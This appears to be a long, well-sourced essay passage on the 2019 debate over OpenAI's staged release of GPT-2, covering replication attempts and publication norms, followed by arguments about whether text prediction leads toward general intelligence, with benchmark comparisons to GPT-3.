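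OpenAI planned the press coverage, briefing selected journalists under an embargo, and their stories all came out on 14 February. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called this a fairly normal way to announce research. Lipton thought OpenAI often used its blog to publicise immature work and play up the safety angle. He gave the example of a *New York Times* story about a result he found unsurprising, that a reinforcement learning agent with the wrong objective behaves badly. Many alignment researchers considered that problem central to their field, so part of the disagreement was about whether this kind of safety research deserved attention.

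Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied to Anandkumar on Twitter that the company was worried about impersonation and fake news. He seems to have meant it, since he had made a similar case six months before the GPT-2 announcement. He argued in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that researchers should, in rare cases, keep potentially harmful work unpublished. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed with him. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought researchers should instead publish such work and discuss technologies or policies that could reduce the harm.

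Lowe admitted that outsiders could not know OpenAI's main motive, and noted that publicity probably brought the nonprofit donations. He found its concern easy to believe because he knew many of the people involved, though this is weaker evidence for readers who didn't know them. Lipton, though irritated, thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI could have been worried about misuse and also have enjoyed the attention it got for saying so.

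The charge is about OpenAI's character, and GPT-2 would have been just as useful to a spammer whatever the company's motives. Lowe similarly wrote that the issues deserved serious attention even if greed or hype had driven OpenAI to raise them. He was particularly disappointed by well-known researchers who had made sarcastic jokes about the decision because, he wrote, students copy the attitudes of famous people in their field, as he remembered doing himself.

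### The cost to academics

Training a large model takes expensive computers and a lot of data, so university researchers rely on companies to share what they build. Anandkumar said OpenAI's decision put academics "at a big disadvantage". Zhang feared that OpenAI was influential enough that other laboratories would copy it and end the culture of sharing that had helped the field move so quickly.

Both Zhang and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also worried about whether others could check the results. Zhang was willing to believe OpenAI's figures because of its record, but noted that less honest groups could make claims nobody could test. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) acknowledged that companies normally keep their products to themselves, but argued that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research and written an academic paper about it, and that academic norms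 require authors to give others enough information to replicate the results.

OpenAI's reply lay partly in what it did share, including the paper, the smallest model and, later, access for selected partners. Lowe thought OpenAI had reported its samples more honestly than most researchers do. It had posted hundreds of unselected outputs and stated how many attempts each of the polished ones had taken, a detail he had left out of his own papers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, credited OpenAI for its partnerships, arguing that complete secrecy would have favoured large institutions over small ones.

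The partnerships were a limited remedy, since only four institutions had them by August and OpenAI chose them. For everyone else the loss was mostly temporary, because they could study the smaller models as they came out and had the largest by November, though not the full training data. When Mitchell's article appeared on 18 November, the weights she described as withheld had been public for almost two weeks.

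The complaint outlasted GPT-2. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to a question about releasing model weights by saying that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history", but that not all of his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison 2025). In the summer of 2026, Artzi wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open models were "a lifeline for academic research", including his own, but accepted that the security arguments against them had some merit.

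### What it would cost to build a copy

Howard tried to work out whom OpenAI was keeping out. OpenAI had not given the cost of training GPT-2, so he started from the original GPT, which had taken one month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. He assumed that improved methods would roughly cancel out any extra passes through the data, so he estimated that GPT-2 had needed ten times as much computing.

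| Approach | Equipment | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Ten cloud servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server | 1 month | About $50,000 |
| Buy | Eight processors and a machine to run them | 10 months | About $20,000 |

Howard doubled the first figure to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Many small organisations could not afford that, but a government could. He thought the model was most likely to be misused by a foreign power expanding its existing disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's policy would therefore stop people who might help build defences, while doing little against the most dangerous users.

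OpenAI replied that it was only trying to gain time, and Howard thought a delay of a couple of months was worthwhile. He compared it to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that exploits a flaw before anyone has prepared for it is called a zero-day attack, and Howard did not want AI researchers to decide that zero-days were acceptable. He could not say whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, because releasing it would bring misuse sooner but withholding it would leave people with weaker defences and less understanding.

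Zhang was more confident, because he thought publicity was the defence. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. People who know about Photoshop will doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs partly because few people then knew this was possible. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter photographs, and society survived because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of generated text.

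The comparison with Photoshop works less well for text. People have always known that written claims can be false, so learning about GPT-2 does little to help them judge a particular article. Lowe was more concerned about volume. He argued that propaganda campaigns work because people are influenced by how many others seem to share a view. A reader who knows that some comments are fake still cannot tell how many real people are behind the rest, and a reader who responds by doubting everything will also doubt what is true.

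Even Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for especially dangerous deceptive technologies. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was one of them, he wanted it to commit to a release date. OpenAI never committed to one, though by August it had a rough timetable.

### Practising before the danger is real

The best argument for withholding GPT-2 holds even if the model was not dangerous. OpenAI had hoped to start a discussion of the rules for publishing risky work. If a dangerous system ever appears, its developers will have little time to work out those rules and persuade their rivals to follow them, so it would be better to practise on a system where mistakes do little harm.

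Lowe made this case to his fellow researchers, writing that someone's work would eventually be open to serious misuse and asking whether the field should wait until then to decide how to handle it. He suggested a workshop at a large conference and a safety checklist for authors, modelled on the reproducibility checklist they already used. He also criticised OpenAI for inviting comments by email, because he thought the discussion needed to be public.

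By August the practice seemed to be having some effect. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, which distributes language models, had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345M version of its own text generator. OpenAI had also begun a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group. These cases are encouraging, but a company may have commercial reasons for withholding its largest model, and OpenAI was reporting on the success of its own idea.

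However, if a laboratory warns about a model and nothing much happens, people will be slower to believe the next warning, which may matter more. Lipton wanted a serious public discussion of the risks of machine learning, and he thought that mixing publicity with a shallow account of the dangers was already making one less likely.

In 2024, Clark judged that the warning about GPT-2 had been right but too early. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark recalled a saying among financial traders that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. People who issue warnings can similarly run out of credibility. Practicing on harmless systems can therefore damage their credibility unless they describe it as practice. OpenAI tried to do this by calling its decision an experiment, but it also listed ways criminals might use the model, and journalists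 wrote about those.

### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already gone much further than OpenAI. In November 2018, its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness. The Verge discussed the policy alongside OpenAI's three months later, and MIRI's newsletter linked to that article and to the essays by Howard and Lowe.

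Both policies involved secrecy, but they had little else in common. OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, so it withheld the model and published a paper explaining how it worked. MIRI feared that open publishing would help others build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. Withholding only the code would not address that fear, because the danger lies in the ideas. MIRI also kept its results private unless someone made a case for publishing them, while OpenAI needed a reason to withhold a model.

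MIRI's nondisclosure policy caused a smaller dispute, probably because few machine-learning researchers depended on its work, which was largely mathematical. Critics of OpenAI could read the GPT-2 paper, try the small model and argue about whether the large one was dangerous, but nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its unpublished results were important enough to hide. If nondisclosure became a general habit, outsiders would find it very hard to notice a false alarm.

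### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5B-parameter version of GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy (2019) estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May. He had never used a transformer before the project.

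Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost up to $100,000. Leahy spent 600 to 800 euros, because Google lent him its specialised chips for free through a programme for researchers. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he mentioned it to the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He ended up with a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's and trained the model on it for about a week. OpenAI's hope of limiting who could copy GPT-2 depended partly on the cost, most of which Google had covered for Leahy.

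Leahy explained his reasoning in an essay of about 11,000 words. He thought releasing the model might push people to deal better with online misinformation. He was also sceptical of relying on software to spot fakes, since this would only shift people's trust from their own judgement to the detector. He asked readers for counterarguments and promised to change his plans if they persuaded him.

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and he talked for about an hour with Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu. He was impressed by how respectful they were and how much they had debated the decision internally. Clark told him more about the possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work, but he was still not convinced that he should withhold his model.

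Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, where much of the technical work fell under the nondisclosure policy, changed Leahy's mind. Leahy came to believe that the dispute mattered beyond GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and by then researchers would need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. Careers and profits depend on publishing first, so a researcher who pauses to check for dangers risks losing out to one who doesn't. Leahy wanted it to become normal to delay publication for safety, and he thought the community should not punish people for concerns that later proved mistaken.

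Six days after his first essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. His new position also included the idea that false alarms do less damage if people agree in advance to forgive them. But a laboratory that could count on forgiveness would have an easy excuse for withholding valuable work.

By then it had also become clear that his copy was poor. In Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), he admitted to several beginner's mistakes, including mixing his test data with his training data, which had spoiled his earlier measurements. With OpenAI's help he could now compare the two models properly. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better:

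| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Leahy's score as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 had scored about 35, where lower is better. The record before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy's model was therefore worse than models anyone could already download, and he doubted it was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

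He had used at least as much computing power as OpenAI, so the difference came from details. OpenAI had not published its training code, and Leahy had to guess some of the settings. He used a different method for adjusting the parameters because the standard one needed more memory than he had, and he collected and prepared his own web pages. He believed he had found the faults and that they would be easy to fix. His failure suggests that withholding the code and data slowed an inexperienced imitator, though perhaps not by much.

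Leahy gave up less by withholding his copy because it was weak, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. He said that learning how bad the model was had tempted him to publish it, since it could do little harm, but that he wanted to show good faith before someone succeeded in replicating GPT-2. He also thought that a more skilled person might save computing time by starting from his model. He had already published a smaller model, though, slightly larger than any OpenAI had released. In a later interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he talked about building and openly releasing a model like GPT-3.

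People in the AI safety community disagreed about what to learn from the episode. Some were delighted that a stranger who thought OpenAI was wrong had asked for arguments before acting. A sceptic suspected that attention from prestigious people had swayed Leahy more than their reasons had, and that once his model turned out to be weak, a thoughtful refusal to publish was the most flattering way to back out of releasing it. This doesn't fit well with the order of events, because Leahy still intended to publish after a friendly hour with OpenAI. Another critic thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. That would have been more courteous, but Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if the plan hadn't been public.

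Those who praised Leahy often mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described. When any one of several people can release something, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose that five groups have copied a model and that each, judging independently, has a 20% chance of concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the model is released about two times in three, even though each group would probably have withheld it. Leahy avoided the curse by weighing other people's judgement against his own.

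### The replica that came out

Two other students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University, did release their 1.5B-parameter replica in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Gokaslan and Cohen (2019) wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they were master's students with no experience of language modelling, and that they had replicated many of the results in OpenAI's paper. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and saw no point in holding back a model that was so easy to build.

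Press reports put the cost at about $50,000, which matches Howard's estimate for renting the equipment. This was the estimated value of the cloud computing, and Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* noted that the real cost was much smaller. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, counts the replica as a success and as proof that a skilled person with bad intentions could have made one too. That conclusion may need qualifying, since Leahy had the same kind of resources and got a much worse model. Gokaslan and Cohen also built their version by modifying the published code of GROVER, the fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and Leahy did not mention having such help.

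Their second reason for publishing also came from GROVER. Zellers and colleagues, who developed it, had argued that a strong text generator is among the best tools for detecting its own output. A model trained to produce convincing articles also encodes which words it tends to choose, and developers can train it to recognise those patterns in an article of unknown origin. On this view, a laboratory that withholds its generator also withholds the best detector. OpenAI called the GROVER team's approach promising, but also noted the team's finding that readers could judge GROVER's articles more plausible than propaganda written by people.

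The GROVER team initially held back the larger versions of its model in May, which OpenAI counted as staged release. The team's argument for giving defenders access is also weaker than it sounds when applied to GPT-2. OpenAI's best detector was built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and was trained on samples of GPT-2's output that OpenAI could share without releasing the model. GROVER's own detector also missed most of the text from the Middlebury team's fine-tuned models. Defenders do need the weights to fine-tune their own versions and learn to detect the output, which is probably the better reason for giving them access.

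Leahy and the Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, all thought that others could build GPT-2. Leahy concluded that he should help to establish a habit of restraint before it mattered, while Gokaslan and Cohen concluded that restraint was pointless and that publication would at least help people to prepare. Either side could make the model public without the other's agreement, so from August people could get elsewhere what OpenAI withheld until its final release in November.

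### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Both sides of the dispute borrowed from computer security. OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Howard wrote about zero-days. Some security researchers drew on their own experience to defend a more open approach. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, researchers who had worked with OpenAI on a report about the malicious use of AI explained why they had published models and code that someone could conceivably misuse. They wanted a careful debate before each release, without presuming that the answer would be no.

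In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether the comparison with computer security was a good one. They used the argument over language models to show how heavily AI researchers relied on ideas from computer security, then set out a framework for comparing how publication affects misuse in different fields. They concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security, and that AI researchers were right to think hard about what they share.

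When someone reports a flaw in a web browser, the maker can fix it by sending every user an update, but no update can stop people from believing a fake news story. Websites can install detectors, but these make mistakes, and a forger can adjust the model to avoid them. Knowing about the weakness therefore helps defenders less than it would with a browser flaw, while an attacker who downloads the model can use it immediately.

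This does not always justify secrecy. Publication adds little danger if attackers would soon have the technology anyway, and that became more plausible for GPT-2 with each replica. In February, OpenAI could reasonably hope to keep the full model from most spammers for a few months. By November, withholding it still hindered academics somewhat but no longer kept the technology from anyone who could download the Brown replica.

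## Scott Alexander's case that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence

Most of the public argument about GPT-2 was about spammers, propagandists and OpenAI's motives. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was more interested in what the model implied about intelligence. In two posts published within a week of the announcement, he argued that a program trained only to predict text had learned skills nobody had tried to teach it. He thought human brains might learn in much the same way, and that a more powerful version of GPT-2 might therefore learn far more.

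Soon after Scott Alexander made this argument, Rohin Shah referred readers of the Alignment Newsletter to Slate Star Codex for a more detailed version of his own view of GPT-2.

### Prediction and dreaming

In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), Alexander discussed GPT-2's continuation of a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs. The prompt did not mention *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model added Aragorn, Gandalf and a magic ring, and gave the heroes speeches about never forgetting the battle. However, characters appeared and vanished for no reason, the story jumped to two hobbits in Rivendell, and the number of rings changed. Alexander thought the story read like a dream, and he did not think the resemblance was a coincidence.

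Alexander drew on a theory that the brain is largely a prediction machine. In this theory, the brain takes in sense data, guesses what will come next, and builds a model of the world because a good model improves the guesses. Someone who hears chirping can predict more if they have the concept of a bird, such as whether a winged animal is nearby and whether the noise will stop if they shoot at it. People predict language in a similar way, and most complete "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before they notice that anything is missing.

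GPT-2 makes the same kind of guess about text. Alexander argued that a program can't model language well without also modelling the world. When asked for a homework essay on the causes of the American Civil War, GPT-2 wrote about slavery, states' rights and the Confederate flag. Several of his readers noticed that it also wrote like a schoolchild padding an essay to reach a word count. One reader who worked in the field pointed out that GPT-2 would not have imitated a homework essay without the word "homework" in the prompt.

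The comparison with dreams came from the researchers Hobson, Hong and Friston, who hold that the brain runs the same predictive model awake and asleep. The senses correct the model's mistakes during the day, but these go uncorrected during sleep. When GPT-2 writes, it similarly builds on its own words without checking them against anything outside.

Alexander was less sure why uncorrected predictions are so strange. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the sleeping brain is simplifying its model, but Alexander admitted he did not understand their argument. Machine-learning researchers told him about older kinds of network that have to generate imaginary data as part of their training. His own, simpler guess was that keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of prediction, and therefore the first thing a weak predictor gets wrong. He speculated that the sleeping brain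 might run at 5% of its capacity, which would make it about as good as the best AI of 2019.

This last guess matters most for his later argument because, if it is right, the gap between GPT-2 and a waking person is one of power. The evidence for it is thin, since two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons and his 5% figure was an illustration, not a measurement. Alexander also wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say prediction is all the brain does. Interweave Consulting (2019), a blog that summarised his posts that March, dropped this qualification and credited him with the thesis that all intelligence is predictive modelling.

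GPT-2 also needed far more text than any person reads. At six characters a word, the 40GB of WebText comes to nearly seven billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day about 150 years. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that many words, and a person who has seen one deer can usually recognise the next. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-2, since children can also see and touch things and evolution has given their brains a head start. But it suggests that even if the brain is a predictor, it learns much more from each example than GPT-2 did.

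### Skills nobody had taught it

After the first post, a machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander to say he still thought GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet and returned a slightly unappetizing slurry. In his second post, which SSC Podcast (2019) also released as audio, Alexander accepted this description but argued that people do the same with their experience and just blend it more finely. His example was a student copying the sentence "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". A careless plagiarist copies it exactly, a more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one rearranges the sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism.

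Alexander expected readers to object that people have original ideas. His *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019) replied that most fantasy novels are copies of Tolkien or of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and that Tolkien blended a wider range of history and art. Scientists find patterns in reality that nobody has seen before, so on this view Einstein was a very good pattern-recognizer. This defines "pattern recognition" so broadly that it is hard to imagine any thinking it would exclude. Calling GPT-2 a pattern-recognizer is then no longer an insult, but it also tells us little about how close GPT-2's abilities are to Einstein's.

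Alexander noted that GPT-2 had picked up what he called faculties, such as counting from one to five in a list, matching a phrase to its acronym and writing a sort of poetry. Nobody had trained it to do these things. It learned them because they help to predict text. Alexander suggested that reason and deep understanding are also faculties, which AI systems did not yet have but could learn.

OpenAI had tested some of these untaught skills more carefully. The GPT-2 paper gives scores for translation, summarising and question answering, none of which the model had practised as a separate task:

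| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Stronger result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating French into English | BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5, the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarising news articles | Average ROUGE | 21.4 | 32.8, a specialised summariser |
| Answering questions about a passage | F1 | 55 | Nearly 89, a system based on BERT |
| Answering factual questions without a passage | Exact answers | 4.1% | 30% to 50%, systems that search for the answer |

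BLEU and ROUGE score a text out of 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with one written by a person. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "red barn" and the model writes "big red barn", two thirds of the model's words are in the answer and all of the answer's words are included, so F1 is 80.

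To test translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then a new English sentence and an equals sign for the model to continue from. It scored only 5 on translation into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. But they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText, and later found only about 10MB of French in it, or one part in 4,000. Earlier work on learning translation without paired examples had typically used about 500 times as much French.

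Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a short version of a long post. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, which averaged 21.0. They also confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. But the score fell by 6.4 points without "TL;DR:", so GPT-2 had learned that a summary should follow the abbreviation, even though it wrote poor ones.

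The best result was on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 training examples available for the task. Some of this performance came from shortcuts. For instance, GPT-2 often answered "who" questions with just a name from the passage.

GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly when it had no passage to read. The smallest version did no better than a baseline that gave the most common answer to each type of question, which was right 1% of the time. The full model's probabilities gave some indication of when it was right, since it correctly answered 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

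These results give some support to Alexander's claim about untaught skills, mainly because an equals sign between sentences in two languages or an abbreviation after an article was enough to change what the model did. They give less support to his description of the skills as requiring "a certain precision of thought", since the model's summaries barely beat randomly chosen sentences.

### The step to general intelligence

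Put in order, the argument of the two posts runs roughly as follows:

1. To predict varied text well, a program needs many different skills.
2. GPT-2 acquired some of those skills although nobody trained it for them.
3. The brain also learns much of what it knows by predicting.
4. GPT-2 falls short of the brain mainly because it is less powerful.
5. A more powerful predictor could therefore learn the other skills that make up general intelligence, including reasoning.

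The first two steps are close to what OpenAI had written. Shah explained the idea in the Alignment Newsletter by comparing tasks with examples. A good image classifier may need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, so a generally capable system may need hundreds of thousands of tasks. Nobody wants to design that many, but ordinary text already contains a huge variety of them.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because GPT-2 could be missing something that a larger model would also lack. Alexander defended the step with a thought experiment about P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Suppose a predictor has nearly unlimited computing power and training data, including many proofs. The simplest model that predicts the next step of any proof would probably mirror the structure of mathematics, or the brains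 of mathematicians. If someone then prompted the predictor with "P ≠ NP", it would predict one step after another until it had a proof. Alexander thought the predictor would still be a pattern-matcher, and that its proof would show that intelligence is pattern-matching at a high enough level.

The thought experiment shows that "it only predicts text" is a poor argument that a system could never do mathematics. It doesn't show that anyone could build the predictor, since it assumes almost infinite resources. The prompt is also a problem, because the many proofs that P ≠ NP published so far have all been wrong or have failed to convince mathematicians. A program that accurately predicted what follows the prompt on the internet might therefore write another bad proof, even if it contained all the mathematics needed for a good one.

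Alexander wrote that he was not trying to play up GPT-2 but "trying to play down humans", because he thought people do more of what GPT-2 does than they like to admit. The post is therefore less of a forecast than its title suggests, since someone could accept his low opinion of human thought and still expect general AI to take a century.

Shah took GPT-2 as support for the idea that prediction at scale could lead to generally capable AI. Many people had assumed that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation, was "AI-complete", meaning that only a generally intelligent machine could pass it. Shah saw GPT-2 as some evidence that machines would pass the test before they became generally intelligent.

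These two conclusions are in slight tension. Most of the excitement about GPT-2 came from how human it sounded, but if a program can sound human without general intelligence, then sounding human is weak evidence of progress toward it.

### Fluent when skimmed, absurd when read

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin, a blogger with graduate training in mathematics, reported that OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them. When she read them attentively, she found contradictions and absurdities. The Tolkien story mentions morning mist and the day turning to dusk in the same sentence. In a speech, a resurrected John F. Kennedy says that scientists rebuilt his brain from a sample taken near his upper chest, and that a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres. The unicorn story suggests that unicorns began when a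 human met a unicorn.

Some of Constantin's acquaintances could not find flaws in GPT-2's text even when she asked them to look. She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test against "humans on autopilot". Her own attention had also slipped without her noticing. She had spotted the nonsense in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but missed it in one about video games, which did not.

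She linked this to *Better Babblers*, an essay the economist Robin Hanson had written before GPT-2. After eighteen years as a professor, Hanson thought the median student learns mostly "low order correlations", such as which words go together and which combinations sound good. A student can write a decent essay this way, but most students get a question wrong when the correct answer differs from the one the usual associations suggest. Hanson called such talk babbling and found it in polite conversation, TED talks and pundits' discussions of quantum mechanics.

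Hanson, Constantin and Alexander agree that much human speech resembles what GPT-2 does. Alexander treated careful reasoning as another faculty that prediction could produce, but Constantin thought it was a different kind of activity. She had argued in 2017 that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. GPT-2's samples fitted that division well but didn't prove it, because a weak predictor would also write fluent nonsense if, as Alexander had guessed, logical consistency is simply harder to learn than style.

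Some of Constantin's evidence about people was weaker than her reading of GPT-2's samples. She wrote that she could not tell from casual conversation how well someone reasons. The job applicants she had interviewed all seemed bright, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. Several readers replied that they usually could tell, and she accepted that her experience might be less universal than she had assumed. Another reader objected that people who fail at mathematics may still have a unified picture of the world that they never put into formal terms. He thought GPT-2 had no such picture and said he would have been amazed if it had.

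Readers who cannot follow a paragraph often assume that it makes sense and that the fault is theirs. Constantin thought that once programs could produce endless plausible paragraphs, readers should instead act as if they had never read the ones they could not follow.

### Gary Marcus's questions

Hanson's professor tests understanding with questions for which the usual associations give the wrong answer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, tried something similar on GPT-2 and published the results in The Gradient in January 2020. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* mentions Alexander's argument as an example of the enthusiasm for the model.

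Marcus saw GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical dispute. Nativists hold that people are born with some knowledge, or at least with a mind already organised to understand things such as physical objects. Empiricists, often associated with John Locke, hold that experience and a general ability to learn are almost enough to explain what people know. Nobody could test this directly in Locke's time, but GPT-2 starts with very little built-in knowledge and learns from an enormous amount of text, so Marcus thought its successes and failures would be evidence about the dispute.

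Marcus tested GPT-2 with openings that any adult could complete. In one, there are six frogs on a log, two leave, and three join. GPT-2 gave the number now on the log as seventeen. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house". It correctly supplied a number in the first case and a place in the second, but neither answer follows from the story. Marcus concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them and that the empiricist approach had failed a well-funded test.

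Marcus's questions are good evidence that GPT-2 could not reliably keep track of a simple situation, but weaker evidence about what any predictor could learn. He chose questions that he expected to be hard for the model, and a program that continues text might not give the correct answer to a puzzle about frogs even if it could work it out. It is also hard to settle the question about Locke with one model. A network with 1.5 billion parameters might fail because learning from text is not enough or because the network is too small, and only a larger network could help to tell these explanations apart.

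The forum post *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* looked for a test on which the model might do better. It gave the 1.5B version a sentence in which Indiana Jones ducks to avoid being decapitated, followed by the beginning of a definition of "decapitated". The first continuations included "to be slain" and "to chop off", which is close to the right meaning but doesn't mention the head. The post argued that the word belongs to a network of related ideas, so GPT-2 can express the same thing in another way if someone blocks its first choice of word. This is a modest kind of understanding, and Hanson's low-order correlations could explain much of it.

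In another Slate Star Codex post, *Meaningful*, Alexander made fun of the debate over whether language models understand what they say. At the end of its parable, two angels discuss human beings. One says that humans probably don't know what anything means, but that it is impressive how far they get by manipulating symbols made from sense data. God admires the pretty patterns. The joke is a good reply to critics who say that a text predictor cannot mean anything because it only has words, but it does not address the frog example, in which GPT-2 got the number wrong.

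### What GPT-2's grammar implied

Shortly before Marcus's essay appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist had responded to some of Marcus's other writing. In 2019 Marcus had complained that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the way the parts of a sentence combine into a whole, and has only a mass of complex correlations without structure. nostalgebraist admired Marcus's earlier work on the subject, especially his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and thought that GPT-2 was a success by that work's standards.

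The book contains an argument about why certain simple networks cannot learn general rules. A unit in such a network multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and passes the total on:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

During training, the adjustment to each weight is proportional to its input. If the input x₂ is zero in every training example, the adjustment to its weight, w₂, is always zero too, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. Suppose a network has to copy four-digit binary numbers but is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. It never learns what to do with a 1 in the last place, and it learns that the answer always ends in 0. Given 7 (0111), it will probably return 6 (0110). A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the number.

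Marcus concluded that minds need more structure than this, such as rules that apply to any item and phrases that can contain other phrases. But he was arguing against particular networks, and other designs can avoid the problem. A transformer, for example, uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about a word in one position carries over to the others.

Marcus and many linguists also believed that grammar by itself requires structured representations. GPT-2's grammar was excellent, so nostalgebraist argued that if good grammar requires structure, GPT-2 must have that structure somewhere in its parameters, even if the design doesn't show it. Marcus could still say that grammar does not need structure, but he would have to give up much of his argument against the older networks.

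One possible reply is that compositionality concerns meaning, which involves the relation between words and things in the world, and GPT-2 never encountered those things. nostalgebraist thought this was true but trivial, because it applies to any program that works only with text. It would also fail as a criticism of deep learning in general, since some networks caption pictures and so connect words with what they describe.

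A reader of the post offered a better example for the other side, GPT-2's claim that a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla. The sentence makes both comparisons grammatically, but they are false. nostalgebraist was right that this sort of grammar needs explaining, but it can exist without a reliable picture of the world, as Marcus argued.

Readers disagreed about how surprised linguists should have been. Some said researchers had long assumed that associations govern the lower levels of speech, such as choosing the next word, so GPT-2 was mostly an engineering achievement. Others remembered linguists insisting that nothing like it could work. About a year later, nostalgebraist still liked the post but thought some of its claims had become implausible and others gave readers wrong impressions.

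### What larger models could do

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and a similar design. This made it a reasonable test of Alexander's fourth step, that the main thing GPT-2 lacked was power. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, ran GPT-3 on several of the same tasks:

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
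|---|---|---|
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| Questions about a passage, F1 | 55 | 81.5 |
| Factual questions, exact answers | 4.1% | 29.9% |

GPT-3's prompts for translation and factual questions included worked examples, as GPT-2's had, though GPT-3 could take more of them. OpenAI had also stopped trying to remove other languages from the data, so some of the improvement in translation came from training on more French. Even so, the gains were large. OpenAI had reported in the GPT-2 paper that scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the model's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. That is encouraging for developers who can afford larger models, but each further gain costs about ten times as much as the last.

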